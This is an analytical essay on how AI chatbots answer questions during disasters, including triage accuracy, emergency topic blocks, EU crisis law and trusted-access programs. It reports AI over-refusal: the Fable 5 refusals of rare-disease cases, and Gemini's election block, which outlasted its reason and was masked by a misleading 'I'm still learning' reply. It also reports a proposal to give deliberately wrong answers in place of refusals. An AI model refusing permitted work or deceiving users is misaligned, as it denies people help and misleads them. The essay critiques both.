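Disaster requests fall roughly into three groups: safety-critical information, instructions that normally call for a professional, and information hazards. The case for giving safety-critical information freely is very strong because almost nobody can misuse it. But models seldom refuse these questions, so an emergency policy that cut refusals would make little difference to them, and wrong answers are a bigger problem.

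Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's health product 960 prompts built from 60 written cases. Of these, 64 described either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in people short of insulin. In 33 of the 64 responses (51.6%), the product advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to hospital at once. Of those 33 errors, 28 were about asthma. It made no such error in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

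The headline figure depends heavily on the format of the test, which required the model to pick one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same cases on six other models. On the emergency cases, the models' advice was not urgent enough 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. In all of these free-text errors, the models advised getting care the same day. In 60% of the free-text answers, the model made going to hospital depend on something it asked the patient to check or report, and in a real conversation the patient could reply.

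More recent models still make these mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Across all cases, the three models gave no explicit recommendation in 1.3% to 4.0% of responses, and an emergency policy on refusals could affect at most those responses.

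A model scores well on all these tests by sending sick people to the right place, which is of limited use when that place is closed. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health in some prompts that the patient faced a barrier, such as a lack of transport, and found no significant effect on how urgently it recommended care. That's reasonable for triage, since the illness is just as severe, but a stranded patient also needs to know what to do in the meantime.

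In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) came closer to testing this. They trained a very small model to give first aid on a phone with no signal, and scored its answers to 41 questions on a scale of 0 to 5. An answer that only said to call emergency services could not score above 2. The best version averaged 2.51, and 13.4% of its scores were 0 or 1, the marks for wrong or dangerous advice. A medical professional who marked 40 of the answers gave similar scores. Having the model check its own answers for danger did not raise the average. A large model would almost certainly do better, but it would need a connection.

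Better sources may help more than looser rules. In *DisastQA* (2026), a test of disaster-management questions, GPT-5.2 answered 92.4% of the questions on technological disasters correctly from memory and 99.6% when given the correct source text. There is also some evidence that AI helped in a real emergency. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, an October 2026 review, describes one study in which a triage tool shortened the time to appropriate care during the COVID-19 surge. None of the studies in the review reported a serious injury or death attributable to the tools, but they looked at purpose-built triage software, not general chatbots.

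### Instructions that normally need a professional

The argument matters most for questions that a model would ordinarily refer to a doctor or pharmacist, such as how to close a deep wound or replace one medicine with another. Claude Opus 5's refusals in *HealthBench-Psych* clustered on psychiatric medication and on requests phrased as if from clinicians. There were only ten refusals, but they involved the sort of question people would ask after losing their prescriptions in a flood.

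Accuracy is a more serious difficulty, because a wrong dose can kill. Advice for people with diabetes who fast for Ramadan is a useful comparison, since someone short of food after a disaster also has to adjust their medicines to irregular meals. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* found that 77.2% of 276 chatbot responses fully followed the medical guidelines, while 10.9% were harmful or contradicted them. Such responses were more common in Arabic (13.8%) than in English (8.0%). In an older test, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated between 5% and 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

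False information makes this worse. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* found that when researchers put false medical evidence in the prompt, models often answered as if it were true. People in a disaster pass on rumours about cures, and some will paste them into a chatbot and ask how much to take.

The evidence on poisoning is mostly single cases and expert opinion. Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, says in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns* that AI assistants "can't safely evaluate an exposure", because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. Drummond's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* describes a man who developed bromide poisoning after ChatGPT told him he could replace table salt with sodium bromide. Poison centres naturally want people to ring them, but they also see the results of bad advice.

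Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* reports that an AI platform told the woman to contact Poison Control, and the centre's director praised it for recognising its limits. That was good advice because someone was there to answer the phone. If the line is dead, the model could at least ask the questions Smollin lists and say which warning signs justify a dangerous journey to hospital.

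How much more a model should say depends on what happens to the person if it doesn't answer. The man with the warm insulin could die within days if he has type 1 diabetes and stops injecting, so he needs an answer even if it has some chance of being wrong. The balance is different for the woman with her neighbour's opioids, because her husband's withdrawal is miserable but usually survivable, while an overdose can stop his breathing within the hour. The model can tell her that equal weights of two opioids are not equal doses, explain how to care for someone in withdrawal, and describe the signs of an overdose. It should be much more cautious about giving her a conversion figure.

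A question about doses may also come from someone who intends to take too much. *Between Help and Harm* found that models were more likely to give neutral or even instructional answers when people in a mental-health crisis asked indirectly about methods of self-harm, even when the models could label the message as a sign of crisis. Disasters bring grief and despair, and a policy of answering every medication question more freely would also apply to people in crisis.

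### Information hazards

The argument fails at its first step for information hazards, because the people of a flooded town lose nothing when a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible. The hazard is as large as ever, and it extends far beyond the flooded area and lasts long after the water recedes. A few specialists might genuinely need such details, and trusted access could serve them without changing the rules for the public.

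But the filters that guard against these hazards can also block harmless questions. Fable 5's refusals look like over-refusals, and stating a medical purpose did little to prevent them. The original rare-disease prompt said that the model was assisting a specialist physician, and the model refused nearly everything. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed that framing and asked again, it still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before. An emergency claim typed into the chat would probably have done no better. During an outbreak, a filter like this could block a nurse's question about how a virus damages the liver.

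The remedy is a more precise filter, which would help the nurse in an outbreak and medical students the rest of the year. Testing it would mean measuring both how many legitimate questions it lets through and how many dangerous ones it blocks. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biological research prompts and keeps a separate set of 15 that lack any defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic context. A well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of these. If a provider loosened its biology filter during an outbreak and took only the first measurement, it could repeat Grok-4's failure with far more dangerous material.

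## The case for stricter answers in an emergency

The case for stricter answers mostly concerns ordinary facts that can change within an hour, such as whether a bridge is open or how far an evacuation zone reaches. Dangerous biology is only a small part of it. Officials ordered the evacuation around the Toledo tank between 10:30 and 11 p.m., so the right answer for someone half a mile away changed within that half hour. Even a model with search may find an article written before the order.

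Scale makes these errors worse. If a helpline worker misremembers which shelter is open, a few dozen callers go to the wrong place. A chatbot that makes the same mistake may repeat it to everyone who asks, and people who check with their neighbours will then hear the same wrong answer.

An emergency can also make harmless facts useful to an attacker, such as which hospital is down to its last generator. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Google turned off the live traffic layer in Google Maps in Ukraine because it could show where people were moving. Drivers who asked for directions still got traffic information for their own route. This is a good pattern for a strict policy because it removed the overview an attacker would want and kept most of what a driver needs.

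Another advantage of stricter answers over looser ones is that the provider doesn't need to know who is asking, because users have no reason to pose as paramedics to get a shorter answer.

This reasoning applies to facts about the event itself. It only weakly supports withholding practical instructions, since the way to stop heavy bleeding doesn't change during an emergency. A provider could therefore be more careful when answering questions about a fire's location while still explaining how to treat a burn as fully as before.

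### How often chatbots get breaking events wrong

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists check AI assistants' answers about the news. The assistants did particularly badly on fast-moving stories such as the Myanmar earthquake, and some gave answers that did not reflect the election of a new pope, according to Tech Brew (2025). Popular Information reports that 31% of the responses had serious sourcing problems, and 72% of Gemini's had sourcing issues. Sourcing matters more than usual in a disaster, because without seeing the source, users can't tell how old the information is.

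The most direct evidence on whether models should decline comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. It tested the leading chatbots on ten false claims, presenting each as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt meant to bypass the safeguards (Euronews, 2025). In August 2024 the chatbots gave no answer 31% of the time. A year later they always answered. By NewsGuard's count, the share of responses that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, and the share that debunked it rose from 51% to 65%. In net terms, false answers replaced a little over half of the refusals, and corrections replaced the rest.

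That is some evidence for declining, but less than it first appears. A third of the prompts were malicious, so the error rate for honest users was probably lower. Results also varied widely by model. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate of false claims rose from 7% to 17% while Claude's did not change (The Decoder puts it at 10%). So at least one company's model answered everything without repeating falsehoods more often.

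A few weeks later, after the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk, people asked chatbots to check rumours and got contradictory or inaccurate replies. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) describes chatbots answering confidently before any verified information existed.

Newer models do much better on well-formed questions. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC reporting over two weeks in February 2026. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and at least 88.9% in each of the other five regional services. Over 70% of the errors happened because the model found nothing relevant or answered from a different source on the same subject. When it found the right article,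 it almost always gave the right answer. In a parallel test with answers in the models' own words, accuracy was 16–17% lower.

Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% did much worse when questions contained one false detail, with scores ranging from 70% (Grok 4) down to 19% (GPT-5). Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so noticing the falsehood wasn't always enough. These models all have successors now, but the result is still worrying because people in a disaster often ask questions like this when they have heard a rumour and want to know what to do about it.

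Chatbots also make mistakes about pictures. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to debunk, and it recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Several were about the war with Iran. Grok and ChatGPT both said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv, and Grok called it an Iranian missile attack. Some errors persisted after Full Fact published its correction. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so its count can't be turned into an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its consumer site consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI said the test didn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience.

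Chatbots can also handle questions about a recent disaster well. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chatbots in late 2024 on claims including one that Democrats had created and steered Hurricane Milton, which had struck Florida that October. The chatbots mostly countered this claim with facts and pointed to reliable sources, but they were less firm about recent claims that Donald Trump had staged an attempt on his life. The hurricane claim is much easier to judge than whether a particular road has flooded, though, because a model can reject weather control without knowing anything about the storm.

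### From a link to a blocked topic

The mildest way to make answers stricter is to answer as usual and add an official link. From 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, ChatGPT told people who asked about results to check news agencies such as the Associated Press, or their state or local election board. During a flood, an assistant taking this approach would link to the county's emergency page in every answer about the flood. The link would barely inconvenience the user, but it wouldn't correct a mistake in the answer itself.

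A stricter measure is to let the model draw only on official sources, which limits the errors it can make but doesn't guarantee that it will interpret those sources correctly. The British government tried this for everyday business, not for an emergency, with GOV.UK Chat, which answers from the government's own website. Its developers reported in January 2024 that most pilot users found it useful, but that its answers were not accurate enough for a government site and a few contained made-up information.

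Declining to discuss a breaking event goes further. After a gunman shot at Trump on 13 July 2024, Meta (2024) programmed its assistant to answer questions about the attack with a generic reply that it couldn't provide any information. Meta said early reports of such an event contain enormous confusion and outright conspiracy theories, which a model trained before the event can't sort out. It said it preferred silence to incorrect information (The National, 2024).

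The most severe measure is to block a whole topic. In March 2024, Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about that year's elections anywhere in the world, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024). In July, the block extended beyond elections when Gemini cited the same policy in refusing to discuss the attack on Trump, as Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* reports. FitzGerald and colleagues got stock refusals to 36 of their questions that autumn, all from Gemini.

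A block on a whole topic, such as "the Toledo explosion", is easy to write but would also block first-aid advice. Limiting one type of claim, such as whether a picture from the past day is genuine, would prevent many of the errors Full Fact recorded while blocking much less useful information.

### What happened when social platforms tightened

AI companies have little experience with emergency limits, but social media companies have a lot. The comparison is imperfect because a platform that tightens its rules removes other people's posts, while an AI provider limits its own product. The free speech objection is therefore weaker for AI providers, though users also have an interest in receiving information. The platforms' experience is most useful for understanding when limits start, what they block by mistake and how they end.

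The COVID-19 pandemic led Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to ban false claims about the disease in early 2020. Meta, which owns Facebook, eventually listed about 80 forbidden claims. Between March 2020 and July 2022 it removed 27 million posts and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal, according to its Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its decisions. Twitter suspended more than 11,000 accounts.

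The platforms ended their COVID rules at different times and for different reasons. Twitter stopped enforcing its rules in November 2022, weeks after Elon Musk bought the company. Meta tied its rules to official emergency declarations. In June 2023, the month after WHO ended the global emergency, it lifted them except in countries that still had an emergency in force. YouTube kept some of its rules until December 2024.

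In a 2023 evaluation of Facebook's vaccine rules in *Science Advances*, David Broniatowski and colleagues found no fall in overall engagement with anti-vaccine content after Facebook removed some of it, partly because the platform's design made it easy for people to find more. A chatbot has no pages or groups that can re-form after removal, so limits on its answers should be more effective within the product, though people could still look elsewhere.

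The Oversight Board asked Meta for a public crisis policy in 2021, when it reviewed the company's suspension of Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. In 2022, Meta announced its Crisis Policy Protocol, which has criteria for deciding when a crisis has begun and a set of temporary measures to choose from.

Meta made opposite mistakes in two later cases. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta let its automated filters remove posts on weaker evidence than usual. The filters took down a video of injured and dead children after a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. The Board thought the public had a strong interest in seeing the video. Meta had still not restored the filters' normal settings by 11 December, two months later. During the British riots of 2024, Meta did not designate the country a high-risk location until 6 August, a week after the violence began, and the Board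 criticised it for acting too slowly.

In May 2022 Twitter announced a misinformation policy for armed conflicts, disasters and public health emergencies, and applied it first to the war in Ukraine. Once several credible sources had shown a claim to be false, Twitter would stop recommending posts that made it. It would also cover the most prominent ones with a warning that readers had to click through, and turn off likes and shares. The policy was designed to slow rumours without deleting them, which suits a period when the facts may still change. Elon Musk took over five months later and dismissed many of the staff who would have applied it. It's unclear when the policy stopped having any effect, and no outside evaluation seems to have measured its results.

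### The EU's crisis provisions

The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), allows stricter rules in an emergency. It has two crisis provisions, which DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* explains. Negotiators added the more forceful one, Article 36, in March 2022 because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It lets the European Commission require the largest platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute significantly to a crisis, take measures against any such contribution, and report back.

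A crisis here means extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 91*, lists terrorism, earthquakes, hurricanes and pandemics as examples. A chemical leak in one town would presumably not count.

The Commission can act only on the recommendation of the European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators and votes by simple majority. The company chooses the specific measures. The Commission monitors them and can require the company to review or stop them. Measures can last three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more.

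Several of these limits address complaints from 38 civil society groups, which objected in April 2022 that the draft let the Commission declare an emergency on its own and keep the measures in place for years. The definition of a crisis is still loose. In *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022), ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, asked the Commission to clarify whether a crisis is the same as a "state of emergency" in human rights law. ISD also wanted civil society groups to have a fast way to report wrongful removals, and researchers to get prompt access to data.

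Crisis protocols under Article 48 are voluntary. The Commission can invite platforms and search engines to draw them up, and they might include displaying official information prominently and naming a contact for emergencies. But auditors check whether large platforms follow the protocols they sign, and a failure to do so can count against a platform under the Act's binding rules on risk.

The first test came with the war between Israel and Hamas (DFRLab, *As Israel and Hamas go to war*, 2023). The Commission relied on letters and a recommendation. A commissioner gave platforms 24 hours to explain how they were handling problematic content and mentioned the Act's penalties. Article 19 and Access Now (2024), which campaign for free expression and digital rights, argued that such demands push companies towards heavy-handed moderation, when platforms were already removing too much lawful content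 about the conflict. In *The War On Gaza Is Not An Excuse To Silence People Online*, Access Now also objected to a temporary incident response mechanism that the Commission had recommended in haste.

There is no public sign that the Commission has ever invoked Article 36, so nobody can say how well it works. In November 2025 the Commission announced plans for an incident and crisis protocol, intended to help EU and national authorities coordinate faster during events such as election interference (Jahangir, 2025). On 19 November 2026, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) was still discussing the protocol's development.

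The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties will apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Article 36 covers very large search engines. But the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function might also count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they leave the question open. If an earthquake struck next spring, the Commission could probably require OpenAI to act on the answers ChatGPT finds through search, but its power over the answers ChatGPT gives without searching is less certain.

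### When officials are wrong

A model that relies on official sources will repeat their mistakes. On 28 March 2020 WHO posted on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne, a position it later abandoned. A chatbot restricted to WHO's advice would have repeated this to people deciding whether to open a window. Facebook made a similar mistake with its own list of banned claims. In February 2021 it began removing claims that the virus was man-made, and in May it stopped because scientists and the US government were again treating the origin as an open question.

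But official sources are better on some questions than on others. Officials set the boundary of an evacuation order, so they are the best authority on it, although their web page may be an hour out of date. They can be wrong about how a virus spreads, because that doesn't depend on what they announce. A provider could restrict the model to official sources for orders, closures and shelters, and let it draw on wider evidence for scientific questions. In both cases, the model should give the source of the advice and when it was issued, so that users can judge it for themselves.

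### Where blocked questions go

People who get no answer from a chatbot ask somewhere else, and whether that helps depends on where they go. Gemini's stock reply suggested Google Search, where a user can at least compare several dated reports. Someone who turns to a neighbourhood chat group may get a worse answer than the chatbot would have given.

In their 2025 preprint, FitzGerald and colleagues argued that bluntly shutting down a question may be nearly as damaging as endorsing a conspiracy theory, since corrections can backfire and entrench the belief. Their claim seems too strong, because later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce the backfire effect. But in their own test, Gemini refused to answer so often that it was the worst of the seven chatbots at countering false claims with facts and at pointing users to reliable sources.

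Some companies now prefer to improve a model's answers rather than have it refuse. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic argues that models can help the democratic process if they answer election questions accurately and impartially. But elections have known dates, so a company can test its model for months beforehand, whereas it can't test in advance on the real facts of the first hour after a bombing. Refusing to name a suspect for a short time is also easier to defend than refusing to discuss candidates for a year.

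### Limits that outlast their reason

Google introduced Gemini's block on political questions for the 2024 elections. About a year later, it still had not lifted the block, although competitors had relaxed theirs, according to a TechCrunch report reposted by AIChief as *Google Maintains Strict Limits on Gemini's Political Responses*. A company gets little credit for lifting a limit and takes the blame if the model then gives a foolish answer, so delaying is safer for whoever decides.

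An end date would help, as would a rule that someone senior must sign any extension. Narrow limits are also easier to end. Meta's block on questions about the Trump shooting lasted less than three weeks. After Meta lifted it, the assistant sometimes told users that the shooting hadn't happened, according to Business Insider's *Meta's AI claimed the Trump assassination attempt didn't happen* (2024). The company had waited for the news to settle, but the model still couldn't report it reliably. A provider should therefore test the model on the blocked questions before the end date and, if it fails, replace the block with a milder measure, such as a link to current reporting.

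### Telling users about the limits

In March 2024, Gemini answered questions about candidates with "I'm still learning how to answer this question," according to TechCrunch. This was misleading, because Google had decided to block the subject. By July, the message was that Gemini couldn't help with elections and political figures "right now," which was more honest but gave no reason or end date.

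A useful notice would state what the model isn't answering, why, until when, and where else to look. After a shooting, for example, the notice could state that the model won't name suspects before noon tomorrow because early reports are often wrong, and link to the police department's updates. The case for a notice is strongest when an incomplete answer looks complete. If a model lists three shelters and silently leaves out the nearest one because only a local newspaper has reported it, a family may drive past it.

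A notice that the model is limiting its answers shows attackers which subjects are sensitive, but they would learn nearly as much from the refusal itself, and the notice can be general. For example, users could be told that the model isn't giving live information about hospitals' power supplies, without being told which hospital is in trouble. A notice might also frighten people, but that is a weak reason to hide the limit from those who already know about the emergency.

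Notices in the chat don't reach researchers or journalists who want to know what a company changed across a whole country. A public log showing what each emergency limit covers and when it starts and ends would take a provider very little work. It would spare outsiders the kind of repeated testing that Dai and colleagues had to do, and make it much easier to spot a limit that the provider forgot to lift.

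## The case for extra access for verified responders only

Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the general public. In Toledo, the hazardous-materials crew had to decide how close to the site they could work, so they may have had a use for the temperature at which another tank would fail, while the neighbours two miles away had no use for it. Rules written for everyone give both groups the same general answer about heat. If the fire department had enrolled its crew months earlier, the crew could have had the figures that night, while the neighbours and anyone posing as a firefighter would still have received the general answer.

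Of the five positions, this one deals most directly with who is asking. Checking someone's role takes documents and phone calls, and a provider has time for that between emergencies but not an hour after a tank explodes.

The number of people to enrol is also manageable, because each specialist can help many others. A nurse at a poison centre can use one account to advise dozens of callers in a shift. If the woman with her neighbour's opioids reached that nurse, the nurse could look up the conversion, ask about the husband's breathing and other medicines, and decide how much to tell her. Once epidemiologists and network defenders have separate access, a provider can refuse emergency exceptions in the public product with less worry about failing people who need help.

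In an April 2026 cybersecurity plan, OpenAI called this approach "controlled acceleration", meaning that trusted defenders get advanced capabilities quickly while the company keeps its safeguards and monitoring. According to TechInformed, the plan extends to state and local governments and smaller infrastructure providers. OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that speed matters because AI models can increasingly automate parts of real attacks and so make old security gaps easier to find. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the access it recommends because it sells it, but the argument doesn't depend on this interest.

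### What novices can do with AI help

A provider might as well give everyone frank answers about viruses if beginners could do nothing with them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI models help biology novices with problems that matter for biosecurity. All the work took place on computers, not in a laboratory.

The researchers recruited two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only ordinary web search. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, with or without AI. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and the longest had a 13-hour limit. The main models were from 2025 and included OpenAI's o3 and Google's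 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

After statistical adjustment, novices got about 5% of answers right with web search and over 17% with AI. The 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy reported in the abstract is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87); accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1% and experts 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%, respectively. Experts still outscored novices with AI in molecular biology. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well novices did relative to them.

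AI made no significant difference on one benchmark, a long virology design task. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, which probably removed most of AI's advantage. An error in the instructions and some refusals also made the result harder to interpret.

These large gains on hard questions are a good reason not to open restricted biology help to everyone in an outbreak. They are weaker evidence about weapons, because answering questions about a virus is very different from growing one. The study also found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is a problem for trusted access, because vetting people for a special tier achieves little if the public tier offers the same help. Filters have become much stricter since then, as Claude Fable 5's refusals of rare-disease cases suggest, so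 the figure would probably be lower today.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. In an emergency this would be a terrible policy, because a nurse whom the filter mistook for an attacker would act on the false answer. After a refusal, she would at least know to ask someone else.

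### Who gets extra access for cybersecurity

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers for people whose legitimate work the company's filters block. Anyone can already use Anthropic's general models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Two days |
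| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, it must also run background checks and offer proof of its work, such as testers' certificates or a redacted report. The US government helps review every application for the top tier. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

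Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a network defender who asks about a biological virus gets the same answer as the public. Every tier still bars extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Enrolled users must normally let Anthropic retain their data, for 30 days by default on its Mythos models, so that it can watch for misuse. People review the automated safety flags. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a breach of its policies. It also warns that its filters may still block some permitted work.

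OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) dates the scheme's launch to 5 February 2026. The scheme began with automated identity checks and added tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By the summer, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed a middle level with "more precise safeguards" for verified defenders and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attack testing. Users could test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, and buying a contract didn't guarantee approval.

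### Project Glasswing

Under its best-known scheme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. It chose not to release the model publicly because it feared that the model's hacking ability would make large AI-driven attacks more likely, as Nolan (2026) reported. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations also got access. They used the model to search their own software for flaws before attackers found them.

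By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That is a sensible way to ration a scarce and dangerous tool, but it leaves out nearly everyone who needs it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, and the 200 or so organisations given access are at most one in a thousand of them. The tiered programme has since widened access, and Glasswing members are moving into its top tier.

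Members also learned that they could lose access. The US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A hospital network or power company whose emergency plan depended on the model would have needed another plan.

### Biology and poison centres

Access for biologists is newer and narrower. When Anthropic announced free subscriptions for scientists, it said its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development questions. It also said it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme set up with the US government. Researchers can now apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos 5.2. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers a less restricted service to select institutions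 that already have agreements with the company, and it considers their biosafety and security controls.

Both schemes are for research. A university epidemiologist could probably qualify, but the schemes don't fit poison centres or rural emergency departments well, even though their staff answer urgent questions all day. Adding them would be fairly easy in countries where the state licenses clinicians and there are only a few, well-known poison centres. They would need only narrow access, for example to information on doses and toxicity, and none to information on how to modify a pathogen.

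### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs around 70% of the world's websites. In early August 2026, during an OpenAI-funded audit, the security firm Calif found a way to take over machines running it. Researchers at Google-owned Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies then spent two months preparing fixes and protections before telling the public.

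News of the flaws got out a day early, on Tuesday 20 October, when their reference numbers appeared on forums with the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to Pearlman (2026), in the newsletter *PHP2Shell*. The true score was 9.2. Calif then published a video of its working attack by mistake, and on Wednesday morning another company released software that already contained the fix. The EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. PHP released its patches that Wednesday, but several security companies had already seen attempted attacks.

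Calif reported using only generally available models and no special tools, and it thought that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. So defenders got their head start, about ten weeks before the leak, from early knowledge of the flaw rather than from a more permissive AI. That early knowledge is still a form of trusted access. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for such cases in which the maintainers decide who learns first.

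There is no public record that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google changed a model's refusals, or opened an access tier faster, because of the PHP flaws. Anthropic's new tiers date from 6 October, two weeks before the leak. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber programme for defenders with few resources, which lowers the price but does not change what the models refuse. Anthropic first aimed to decide on applications within seven business days and later set a target of two days for the lowest tier, but it did not link the change to PHP.

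It is less clear whether anyone should have changed the rules. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that attackers had made millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. Four days later, SC Media UK reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but it did not report mass break-ins. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. An emergency rule triggered that Tuesday would have relied partly on a leaked score that was wrong.

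Vetting can be too slow in a crisis. Even with a two-day target, a website operator who applied for Defense Access when the leak began would have heard back on Thursday, after the attacks had started and the patch was out. Mythos access through a cloud company takes about five more business days.

Enrolling before an emergency is the obvious solution, but enrolled teams could still lose access during one. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its user limit in either of the two higher tiers loses access in every workspace until it removes someone. A team already at a 75-user limit could therefore lock everyone out by adding one more person during an attack.

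### Break-glass access

Hospitals have long had to give people access faster than anyone can approve it. Their answer is break-glass access, an override that grants access at once in an emergency, with the use logged and reviewed afterwards. Details vary between hospitals, but it typically works like this:

1. The records system normally lets clinicians open only the records of patients they are treating.
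2. A doctor tries to open the record of an unconscious stranger. A warning appears that the record is restricted and that the system logs every access.
3. The doctor gives a reason, and often re-enters a password. The record opens immediately, without anyone's approval.
4. The system stores who opened the record, when, and what they viewed, and it may alert the privacy office.
5. The extra access lapses after a set time. A reviewer checks whether the doctor had good cause, and the hospital can discipline a doctor who didn't.

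A doctor who logs in to a hospital's system has already proved who they are, so the hospital takes their word only about their need for access. A public declaration confirms that there is an emergency but doesn't establish who is asking for access.

The best-known study of break-glass use, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg's *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), had discouraging results. It examined a Norwegian hospital records system with this kind of override. In one month, about 43% of users invoked the override, and they opened about 54% of patients' records that way. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this was far too common to count as an exception. The log was too large, and the reasons users gave were too uninformative, for anyone to feasibly check it for misuse. The study therefore gives no rate of misuse, and the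 hospital couldn't have known the rate either.

Review can work when someone follows up quickly. In a trial that John Jiang, Nick Culbertson and Ge Bai published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2022, a hospital identified 444 employees who had looked at records without authorisation and emailed a warning to about half of them. Of the warned employees, 2% did it again, compared with 40% of the others. The trial covered ordinary snooping, not misuse of an emergency override, and Culbertson ran a company that sells monitoring software, but the difference is very large.

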